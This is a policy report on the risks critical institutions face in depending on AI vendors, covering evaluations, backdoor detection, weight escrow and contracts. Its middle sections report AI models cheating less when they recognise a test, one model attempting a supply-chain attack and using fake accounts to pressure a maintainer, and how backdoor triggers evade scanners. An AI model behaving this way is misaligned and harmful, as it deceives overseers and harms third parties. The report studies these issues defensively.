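In a 2026 simulation, Leytes tried to estimate what would happen if an attacker compromised one of the banking system's AI vendors. The simulation has 60 vendors, 220 banks, 2,476 links between vendors and the banks they serve, and 1,400 loans and other exposures between banks. A typical vendor serves 32 banks, but the best-connected one serves 194.

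The simulation starts with one compromised vendor and proceeds in steps. At each step the problem may spread to any other vendor that shares a bank with an affected one, and affected vendors may recover by fixing their systems. A bank's operations may deteriorate for as long as one of its vendors is affected, with a probability that rises with its reliance on that vendor and on AI generally. Once a bank is badly impaired, it passes losses to the banks that have lent to it. A bank fails when those losses exceed

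(1 − *φ*) × *κ* × *A*

Here *A* is the bank's total assets, *κ* is its capital as a share of those assets, and *φ* allows for the fall in prices when banks sell assets in a hurry.

Leytes ran the simulation 150 times, with six runs for each starting vendor. Trouble peaked early among the vendors and came later to the banks, where it affected a much larger share. Bank failures were erratic and happened only when well-connected banks were badly impaired. The average loss was 8.3 times as large when the starting vendor was one of the most critical as when it was a middling one, though the most critical vendors were only 3.1 times as critical by the simulation's own measure.

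The data are artificial, and Leytes warns against reading any of the numbers as a forecast for a real bank. The concentration among vendors was also an assumption, so the simulation can't be evidence that real banks are this concentrated. Each vendor's average comes from six runs, so one or two very bad runs may heavily affect it.

The most doubtful assumption is that disruption spreads from one vendor to another through a bank they both serve. That fits an attacker who steals passwords at the bank and uses them to get into its other suppliers, but not provider exit, because switching off Claude does not switch off GPT. An exit would probably spread less widely than the simulated attack but hit all of the provider's customers on the same day. The more useful result is the qualitative one that a vendor's importance can grow faster than its market share, since each additional customer may also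 lend to the others.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A second model from a different provider gives an institution a backup if the first provider exits, but it may offer little protection against error. In 2025 Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a question with four options would agree a third of the time.

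Models from the same provider, or with the same design, tended to make more similar mistakes. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers, so the models that institutions are most likely to buy may be the least independent of one another. Another 2025 study, by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Both studies relied largely on standard test questions, and the pattern may be weaker in specialized work where each bank has its own data and prompts.

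The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that a weakness common to widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk at once. A firm might not notice its error, because its results would match its competitors'.

A bank can measure how much two models' errors overlap by running both on old cases with known outcomes. Suppose each model misses 500 of 10,000 suspicious transactions. If their errors were independent, the second model would catch about 475 of the 500 that the first one missed. If both models missed the same 200, the second would catch only 300.

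## What evaluations can establish

An evaluation is a structured test of a model's behavior, abilities or internal workings. A bank carries out a simple one when it runs old transactions through two models to compare their mistakes. The four main kinds of evaluation require different access to the model and support quite different claims.

| Kind of evaluation | What the tester needs | What a good result supports |
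|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test on the institution's own tasks | Ordinary use of the model and past cases with known answers | An estimate of how often this version fails on similar work |
| Adversarial testing | Ordinary use, skilled attackers and usually the provider's permission | These people, with this much time, did not find a way to make the model misbehave |
| Inspection of the model's internals | The weights, or a provider willing to do the work | The method found no sign of the kinds of hidden behavior it can detect |
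| Checks on how the provider built the model | Signatures and records; for deeper checks, the training data, the code and a lot of computing power | The file is the one the provider released, and perhaps the stated process produced it |

A hospital can run acceptance tests on any model it can buy. In adversarial testing, a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less because attackers keep improving. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique that generates jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a model that passed a careful test in January might have failed one in March.

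### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a grid operator picks 3,000 old outage requests at random and a new model handles all of them correctly. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

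If a model completes 3,000 tests without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. At 300 requests a day, a rate near that limit could still mean a failure every three or four days. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%, and lowering it to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure.

The limit applies only to inputs like those tested, so it is almost useless against a secret trigger. A backdoor might respond to one particular sequence of five tokens, and a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁵ such sequences. If the operator tested the model on 3,000 random texts of 1,000 tokens each, the chance that the trigger would appear in them is about one in three million trillion. Real outage requests are not random text, but an attacker would choose a trigger that never occurs in them.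 The backdoored model would therefore pass all 3,000 tests, and three million more. Its failure rate is below 0.1% on ordinary requests, but may be close to 100% when the attacker supplies the trigger.

The trading firm Jane Street recently hid backdoors in three large models and challenged the public to find them. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, describes one trigger, which was a starting position for the Game of Life (a mathematical game played on a grid) typed out with the letter O and full stops. Given such a grid, the model would work out the next position. Testing a model on outage requests would not reveal this backdoor.

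Crude backdoors are easier to find by accident. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token of a five-token trigger did so about half the time. However, the researchers warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact phrase.

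Acceptance tests can also miss effects that nobody tried to hide. CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the customer was politically sensitive in China. A software company whose test prompts never mentioned the customer could not have seen this pattern. *gersonkroiz's shortform* reports no noticeable difference in an apparent attempt to replicate the finding, but the attempt used only 100 answers per phrase. A test of that size would detect a real rise from 19% to 27%, the largest CrowdStrike reported, less than a third of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 410 answers per phrase. The failed replication is therefore weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding.

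### Searching for hidden behavior

Researchers test detection methods by planting a behavior in a model and asking someone else to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit flaws in how its trainers scored it and to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without being told the objective, and three found it. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and four teams, and people cannot repeat such an exercise once they know the answer.

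Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and trained them not to confess. Some subtly favored Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Others gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, which is close to a backdoor. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. They told the agent that the model it was testing had a planted behavior. After questioning the model, the agent made ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right.

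The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse than the best tool. On the models whose training made them hardest to audit, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. A hostile provider would presumably choose this kind of training, so 22.2% is the more relevant figure for a buyer. A more capable agent might do better. All 56 models had something to find, so the experiment did not measure how often an auditor would wrongly accuse a clean model.

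Customers of an online service have the least evidence to work with. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another 2025 exercise in which seeing only the models' answers was not enough to identify the models that deliberately underperformed. A customer who suspects a hidden limit like the one Fable had at its launch is in much the same position.

For backdoors in open-weight models, Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that works in four steps:

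1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write whatever comes next, 510 times with different settings. Backdoored models tend to recite the examples that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in this text.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary questions and scores three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the question, its answers become unusually predictable, and they differ from its normal answers.
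4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behavior drastically.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the same calculation as before, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

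Even with a much lower false-positive rate, most alarms would be false if backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Among 1,000 models, it would flag about ten clean ones and usually catch the backdoored one, so more than 90% of its alarms would be false. A bank would need a way to investigate an alarm before abandoning a model it depended on.

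Microsoft presents the scanner as needing no prior knowledge of the backdoor, but this is true only of the first three steps. For the last step, the researchers used one measure suited to fixed sentences and another that counted vulnerabilities in code. Testing for a backdoor that makes a model quietly upload files would require a third measure. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner may miss other types of backdoor and recommends it only as one part of a wider defense.

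Later work has exposed weaknesses in this approach. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first idea on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 samples of the model's free writing was related to the backdoor. The paper used simpler sampling than Microsoft's, so it did not test the whole scanner.

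*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that reads the trigger from the weights without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, its first guess was part of the trigger. It failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to the method, and the adaptation did not weaken the backdoors. Attackers can read published methods too, so a high success rate against backdoors that were not designed to evade the method is weak evidence that it would work against a serious attacker.

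Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed much more, namely that the auditor already knows the harmful action and wants to find out what triggers it. The methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The models in the Jane Street contest come closest in scale to those institutions use. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two contestants examined the full weights of three models with 671 billion parameters each. They knew that each model contained a backdoor and could compare it with the clean DeepSeek-V3 model that Jane Street had started from. They found strings that reliably made the models repeat themselves endlessly, but were still unsure whether these were the planted triggers. Their answer for the first model was not the official trigger, a Game of Life grid. tushard did not find the official triggers either, and lists several oddities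 that Jane Street had to tell contestants were not backdoors.

A bank that buys a model usually knows less than any of these searchers. It doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and if it suspects the provider itself, it has no clean original for comparison.

### Checks on how the provider built the model

If an institution cannot find a backdoor in the finished model, it can try to check the process that produced it. The simplest check is to compare the file's fingerprint with one the provider has signed. This detects tampering after the provider signed the file, but not a fault that was already there, as happened with SolarWinds' updates.

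Records of the training data could reveal more than evaluations, but many providers keep those records private. NVIDIA's page for Moonshot's Kimi K3 lists the training data's size, collection methods and labeling methods as undisclosed, so outsiders cannot check what the model was trained on.

Even with full records, an inspector would have an enormous amount to read. Suppose an attacker has put 250 poisoned documents, the number that sufficed in the gibberish experiment, into a collection of 250 million. An inspector who read 10,000 documents chosen at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and might not recognize it.

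The most demanding check is to repeat the training. Repeating all of it is unrealistic, but a provider could save the weights at regular intervals and let an inspector rerun a few short stretches to see whether each one ends close to the next saved copy. If the provider had tampered with one stretch out of 1,000 and the inspector picked ten at random, the chance of catching it would be 1%. A rerun can show that the stated data and code led to these weights, but it can't show that the data was free of poison, because it would reproduce the poison's effects too.

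### When a model recognizes the test

Anyone relying on an evaluation also assumes that the model will behave in service as it did in the test. But a model may recognize that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), and this can change its behavior.

During safety audits, Anthropic examines what goes on inside its models for signs that they change their behavior because they think they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a real choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not publish how much the behavior changed, or in which direction.

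In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a buyer whose test is easy to recognize as one could underestimate cheating by a factor of about five.

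In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and Anthropic's cybersecurity filters off. In the worst result, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted, but this was an attempted supply chain attack by the model itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of the 43 runs.

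In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulation. The model often concluded, on unsound grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was the worst. So a model may behave better because it has noticed a test, or worse because it wrongly believes it is in one. An agent working for a grid operator could do serious damage if it mistook a real emergency for a drill.

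Newer Claude models behaved better in these replays. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested caused the improvement. A hospital has no realistic way to settle a question that two expert teams with this much access cannot agree on. Newer models also do not always behave better. In September, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

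An institution can make its tests harder to recognize by using real past requests, with their original typing errors and attachments. It can also run a new model alongside the old one on live work for a few weeks without acting on the new model's answers. These methods are less reliable for agents that can explore their surroundings. In an April experiment by the institute, an agent confined to a test environment worked out the name of the organization testing it. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model reasoned that the scenario was not real. Buyers would do well to follow the same rule and to give less weight to a pass than to a failure.

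### DeepSeek and Kimi under government testing

A regional hospital or small bank can't do most of this itself and may look to government evaluators. The main one in the United States is NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It found that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned that their security shortcomings and censorship might endanger application developers, consumers and national security. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which UK AISI found to be about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

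CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a company network. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. CAISI adds that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits.

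Most of these findings concern what someone could do with Kimi. They matter to a power company whether or not it buys the model, because attackers can download it. A company that uses the model is more interested in what it might do to the company itself. The censorship results and the tests of whether outsiders can hijack an agent are relevant to that, but the evidence is narrow. CAISI explains that its safeguard tests on another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, measured resistance to jailbreaks written into a prompt, and that anyone running an open-weight model can get around its safeguards anyway. A model could do well on such tests and still contain a secret trigger.

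A government assessment also cannot cover a bank's own alerts or a hospital's own questions, and it quickly becomes outdated. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months after the joint test of K3. Even for the version tested, the score depends on how much computing the testers allow, and UK AISI has shown that raising the usual limits changes the result. Institutions should therefore treat a published cyber score as closer to a minimum than a maximum.

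### Which risks evaluation can reduce

Evaluation works best for refusals, because they are easy to count and the provider has no reason to hide most of them. Refusals in rare emergencies are harder to measure, because few institutions have many examples. If a poison center has only 20 questions about such emergencies and the model answers them all, the true refusal rate on questions of that kind could still be as high as 14%. The center would have to write more questions, preferably with help from staff who have handled real cases.

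An institution can easily detect drift by repeating the same test and keeping the answers, though detecting a small change takes over a thousand prompts. Staff should run the test through the same product, account and cloud provider they use for work. In 2025 and 2026, some of Claude's faults affected only certain servers or only Claude Code, and a test through another route would have missed them.

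Evaluations provide only weak evidence about whether a model has a backdoor. Scanning an open-weight model is worth doing because it takes little effort and could catch a careless attacker or a crude copy. But a clean scan is not a good reason for a ministry to give a model permissions it would otherwise refuse. Customers of an online service cannot scan the weights, and the undetectability theorem shows that they cannot find a well-made backdoor by querying the model.

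Provider exit is hard to predict from evaluations because the cause usually lies outside the model. Tests can show that a second model is ready to take over, but not whether the first will still be available next year. They also can't predict new use restrictions or other decisions the provider has yet to make. In June 2025 the Pentagon helped approve Claude at the highest certification levels for unclassified cloud work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department had not identified any potential supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026, the day before the formal designation. This changed because of a contract dispute, which no test of Claude could have predicted.

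## What escrowed and open weights secure

An institution usually can't predict a provider's exit, but it can arrange in advance to have a copy of the model when the provider leaves. If the weights are open, it can download them. If not, it could ask for escrow, in which the provider deposits the weights and related materials with a third party that releases them to the institution on agreed conditions. Businesses have used escrow for ordinary software for decades, but a model requires more material to be deposited and far more expensive hardware to run it.

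### How software escrow works

Suppose a hospital buys a records system from a small software company and worries that the company may fail. The company (the depositor) gives a copy of its source code to an escrow agent, a firm that stores the code and adds each new version. If the company fails, the agent releases the code to the hospital (the beneficiary), which can then hire other programmers to maintain the system. In a two-party agreement, only the company and the agent sign, and the hospital joins a list of beneficiaries. In a three-party agreement, the hospital also signs, so it can negotiate the release conditions and enforce them itself.

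An unchecked deposit may be out of date or missing a file. The simplest check confirms that the escrow agent can open the files, and the most thorough builds a working system from the deposit alone. In *AI escrow*, the escrow company Codekeeper offers a monthly file check for AI systems and a rebuild that the customer can order, for instance after a model update.

According to Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow*, the beneficiary asks for the deposit, and the agent notifies the depositor and allows time for objections before delivering it. The usual conditions for release include insolvency, the end of operations, a serious breach of contract and failure to maintain the product after formal notice. For AI, Codekeeper suggests adding the retirement or replacement of a model without the customer's agreement. That would probably be the most common trigger, since leading providers retire models regularly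 and none has gone bankrupt.

Bankruptcy is the classic reason for escrow, but it also complicates it legally. In the United States, a bankrupt company's trustee can abandon burdensome contracts, and courts often refuse to enforce a clause triggered solely by bankruptcy. Since 1988, section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code has let software customers with a license keep their existing rights, including those under a supplementary escrow agreement, if they keep paying royalties. They can't make the bankrupt company repair faults or deliver new versions.

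Section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code protects licenses, but a hospital that subscribes to an online model may have bought only a service. The hospital would be safer with a license to the weights that takes effect when it signs, even if it can't use them until the escrow agent releases them. Other countries have their own insolvency rules, so a foreign customer can't assume the same protection.

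### What the deposit has to contain

For a conventional program, the source code is most of what a customer needs. A model's weights do nothing without other software, and a customer who received only the weights might spend weeks reconstructing that software.

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights, with a signed fingerprint | There is nothing to run, or no proof that the file is the right one |
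| Tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers the model takes in | The model receives the wrong numbers and produces nonsense |
| Serving code, with the exact versions of libraries and drivers | The weights may not load, or may need much more memory than expected |
| System prompts and default settings | Answers change in length, format and quality |
| Filters, including the weights of any models they use | The restored system answers requests that the original would have blocked |
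| Tool interfaces | An agent can't search records or run calculations |
| Test suites, with the original system's answers | Nobody can tell whether the restored system behaves like the old one |
| License to run and modify the model | The institution has the files but no right to use or repair them |

Codekeeper would also include training datasets and fine-tuning settings. These would help an inspector investigate a suspected backdoor, but few hospitals could use them to retrain a leading model. They are also probably the materials providers are least willing to hand over.

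The serving code is easy to overlook. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 illustrates the problem. The guide *Kimi K3* from vLLM, a popular serving program, calls for a special version of that program and a recent driver for the chips. One engineer who tried an early version on Nvidia's H200 chips found that it loaded 130 GB of weights onto each chip when about 98 GB should have been enough, which left too little memory for useful work. A rival program loaded the same files at 103 GB per chip and worked.

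The US military has already run into licensing limits with older weapons. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* recounts a 2006 finding by congressional auditors that the Army and Air Force lacked the technical data rights they needed for several systems, including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, which limited their freedom to change how they maintained those systems. An army whose license let it run an escrowed model but not modify it would have a similar problem when the model refused an urgent task.

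The agent also has to confirm that the deposited model is the one the customer uses, which is difficult when the customer sees only an online service. It can ask the deposited model and the online service the same questions and compare the answers, though small differences could be due to chance. Cryptography offers a stricter method. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains how a provider can publish a commitment, which reveals nothing about the model but prevents the provider from later claiming that it committed to a different one. The provider then proves mathematically that the committed model produced a given answer. These proofs take so much computation that they are probably impractical in daily use for a model as large as Kimi K3.

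### The hardware sum

Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, and with 8 bits to a byte, its weights need

2.8 × 10¹² × 4 / 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes

or 1.4 terabytes of memory. The real files are larger, at 1.56 terabytes, because Moonshot stored some of the weights at higher precision. The whole model has to sit in the fast memory of accelerators, the specialized chips that run large models. Kimi K3 uses only a small part of its weights for each token, but different tokens need different parts.

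AMD (2026) ran the model on eight of its MI355X accelerators, which have about 309 GB of memory each. Five would have slightly too little memory for the weights. Eight fit on one standard server board and leave room for the working memory that long documents require. AMD calculated that the model would fill about 71% of the memory even with a document of a million tokens. Nvidia's H200 has only 141 GB, so the weights need at least 12 H200s, and in practice 16, because H200s come in servers of eight.

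Those numbers are enough to start the model, but serving many people at once takes more. In the engineer's report, posted on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, 16 H200s handling 54 requests at a time produced about 147 tokens a second in total, and a typical 512-token answer took a minute.

The bank that receives 1,200 money-laundering alerts a day could manage with this. If each alert took 2,000 tokens of reasoning and summary, the day's alerts would take about four and a half hours, plus the time to read the case files. A hospital would fall behind if 500 clinicians each asked a question between 9 and 10 a.m., because responses of the same length would take nearly two hours. Newer chips would be considerably faster. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators.

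Starting the model took 13 minutes, mostly to load the weights. Fetching them first from an escrow agent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would add about three and a half hours. The agent's waiting period for objections could easily last longer than both. An institution without accelerators would face the longest delay, because the provider's other customers would be trying to buy or rent them in the same week.

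The engineer also had to diagnose two crashes, one caused by network settings and one by 16 processes writing to the same temporary files. Neither fault was serious for a specialist, but either could have held up a hospital's IT department for days. Keeping one such specialist on duty at all hours takes about five people, allowing for leave.

Few hospitals could justify two idle servers and five engineers on their own, but a group of hospitals could share them, or a government could provide them. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic computing infrastructure for a country's government and critical services would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

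### Existing commitments and proposals

No leading provider is publicly known to have placed the weights of a closed model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini in escrow, which would give a customer such as a hospital, bank or ministry the right to receive them if supply ends. Firms such as Codekeeper sell this service, and some smaller AI companies may use it privately.

Anthropic has made the closest public commitment. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, it promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily internally for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the interests of users and researchers and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote at the time, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, that he had seen nothing comparable from other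 AI companies.

Under the promise, Anthropic can bring back a retired model, but customers have no right to demand this. The promise also lapses if the company ceases to exist, which is when an escrow customer would most need the weights. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying subscribers can still use Opus 3, which was retired in January 2026, and that developers can request access. The company did not promise the same for other models, because the cost rises with each one it keeps running.

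Governments have come close to escrow without adopting it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that under the US framework for reviewing new models before release, submitted models would spend up to 30 days in high-security environments with detailed access logs. The models would be held for testing, and no customer could claim them afterwards. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, directs American national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems. It could encourage an agency to ask for escrow, but Woodward and Rogoyski cite it to support using several suppliers.

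*Position* (2025), a policy paper, proposes requiring leading AI companies to release small versions of their best models after a delay, so that outsiders can study safety. Because these versions would be capped at a small fraction of the originals' size, they would be poor substitutes for the originals in a control room.

### Why a provider might refuse

The obvious objection to escrow is that every additional copy of a company's weights, which may be its most valuable property, gives thieves another target. But providers already accept some of this risk when they let cloud companies host their models or deliver a copy to a classified network. An encrypted deposit that is never connected to the internet should be easier to guard than a service used by millions.

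The risk of the weights leaking grows once the customer runs the model. Protected hardware can reduce this risk by decrypting the weights only inside a sealed part of the chip. *TRUCE* (2024) describes this arrangement for testing a model without showing the tester its weights. Software-only protection is less reliable. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) examined TaylorMLP, a method that lets customers run a model from disguised weights, and recovered the original weights.

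Providers can also object that a customer who holds the weights could train away the model's refusals and leave out its filters. The best reply is to release the weights only to vetted institutions and have the protected hardware check that the filters are running before it decrypts anything. This should satisfy a provider whose model helps a hospital write discharge letters, but it is less convincing for a model with the hacking abilities of Mythos. *On model weight preservation*, an essay by the mathematician Olle Häggström, argues that a company with a sufficiently dangerous model may need to destroy the weights in case outsiders steal them or the model copies them elsewhere. An escrow agent's copy would defeat that purpose, so such a model is a bad candidate for escrow. Most critical institutions could do their work with a less capable one.

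Export law is harder to get around. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed the weights of closed models above a certain size under export control, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. The government still has the underlying powers and used them for the June 2026 withdrawal. Lawyers can dispute whether answering a foreigner's questions is an export, but sending a foreigner the weights fits the ordinary meaning of the word much better.

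A foreign hospital could ask the provider to get any necessary license at the start and keep the deposit in the hospital's own country. That would protect the hospital if the provider went bankrupt, but it might not help against a new American order. The June directive also covered transfers within other countries, and an escrow agent with American business would hesitate to defy such an order. An American hospital is in a better position because, with its own copy, it could have kept the model running in June for staff who were citizens or permanent residents, though not for those on work visas.

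Finally, a frozen copy becomes outdated. This hardly matters for a bank that needs 50 working days to change models, since the old copy has to last only ten weeks and will sort alerts as well as it did before. It matters more for a security team, because attackers will be using newer models. A provider can limit the problem by depositing each new version in escrow, as software companies do.

### Escrow, a running copy and open weights

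An institution that doesn't want to depend on the provider's online service can also ask for a copy of a closed model to run in its own network from the start, as the Pentagon did, or choose an open-weight model.

| Risk | Escrowed closed weights | Closed copy already in use | Open weights in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider exit | Work resumes after release, start-up and testing | Work continues if the license allows it | Work continues |
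| Remote updates | Possible until release | None | None |
| Unwanted refusals | Same as the online service until release; afterwards the license decides | Institution can change prompts and filters, but usually not retrain | Institution can retrain the model |
| Backdoor in the weights | Remains | Remains | Remains, but anyone can look for it |

A copy that the institution already runs is the better protection against a vendor's exit, because staff know that it works. Escrow can be cheaper if the institution is willing to wait and can get hardware when needed. Neither helps when the institution's own government orders it to stop using the model. The Pentagon's copies of Claude still worked in March 2026, but the department had to replace them.

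Open weights are the only one of these remedies that doesn't need the provider's agreement, but the license still matters. Thunder Compute's *Kimi K3* explains that an organization may run and fine-tune the model internally, but a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to it. A hospital that relies on such a company could lose its service if that agreement ended, so it should keep its own copy of the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend storing weights locally for the same reason, and having enough hardware to run them.

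Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap as the time since a closed model first reached the same score on a combined index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and it grew only because 29 days passed.

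Epoch AI, a research group, found that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its own index since January 2026. The gap may be wider on unfamiliar work. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to questions they can see. A grid operator that wants a model to find the right three documents may not notice this gap. It can check by running an open and a closed model on last year's outage requests.

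### Whether closed models are the greater risk

Some writers conclude that governments should prefer open weights on security grounds. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government that holds the weights doesn't depend on the vendor's policies or finances, because the vendor cannot take them away. This is right about vendor exit and remote updates, and largely right about refusals, since the holder can retrain the model.

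But the argument concerns what a provider can do after delivery, and a backdoor is planted before delivery. The buyer downloads it with the weights, and the buyer's own training may not remove it. Buyers also usually cannot check how an open-weight model was made. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

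An isolated network limits the damage from some backdoors. A backdoored model can't upload passwords to an outside server without a connection. But it can still delete records or write insecure code, which the institution may then install on machines that are online.

Closed models can contain backdoors too, and customers are even less likely to find them. The likelihood of a backdoor depends mostly on who trained the model and who has altered the copy since, not on whether the weights are open. A closed model on the provider's servers can be interfered with later in more ways, but an open-weight model from a developer the customer distrusts may be more dangerous if it runs as an agent with broad permissions. Closed models are riskier for an institution whose main worry is losing access, but not in every case.

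The choice is awkward for Western ministries because the best open-weight models are Chinese. By Raschka's figures, Ergo is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is a small gap for routine work. Governments may also restrict the Chinese models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. During that debate, a group of American technology companies proposed stricter rules for models that a foreign adversary's companies control or operate remotely, but not for public weights that an American organization runs itself. That distinction addresses the risk that a foreign government reads the data or cuts off the service, but not the risk of a backdoor already in the weights.

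## What contracts can guarantee

An institution that has no copy of the weights depends on what the provider has promised in writing. An institution with a copy may still need a contract to get new versions or help with faults. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model for free usually gets no promises. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), exempts models under a free open-source license from its requirements but advises agencies to check these models before use.

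### Ten clauses

The wording below paraphrases what a careful customer might ask for. Few providers offer all of it as standard.

| Clause | Example wording, in paraphrase | Risk it addresses | What else the customer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | The contract lists every forbidden use, and the provider can't add to the list without the customer's consent | Use restrictions | Tests of what the model refuses |
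| Version pinning | The provider keeps the named model, prompt, filters and settings in service until an agreed date | Remote updates | Regular repeat tests |
| Notice of changes | The provider gives 30 days' notice of planned changes and reports unplanned ones within a day | Drift | Tests, because the provider may not notice a fault |
| Rollback | The customer can return to the previous version for 90 days | Drift | Saved answers from the old version |
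| Retirement date | The provider gives at least six months' notice | Exit | A replacement plan that fits within six months |
| Incident reporting | The provider reports breaches and serious faults within 24 hours and keeps the logs | Backdoors, drift | The customer's own logs |
| Audit rights | The customer's auditor may inspect change records and test the live system | Backdoors, drift | The weights, for any search inside the model |
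| Service levels | The service is available 99.9% of the time and stays below an agreed refusal rate | Drift, refusals | An agreed set of test questions |
| Exit assistance | Supply continues at the same price for six months after either side gives notice | Exit | A second model or a copy, in case the provider can't perform |
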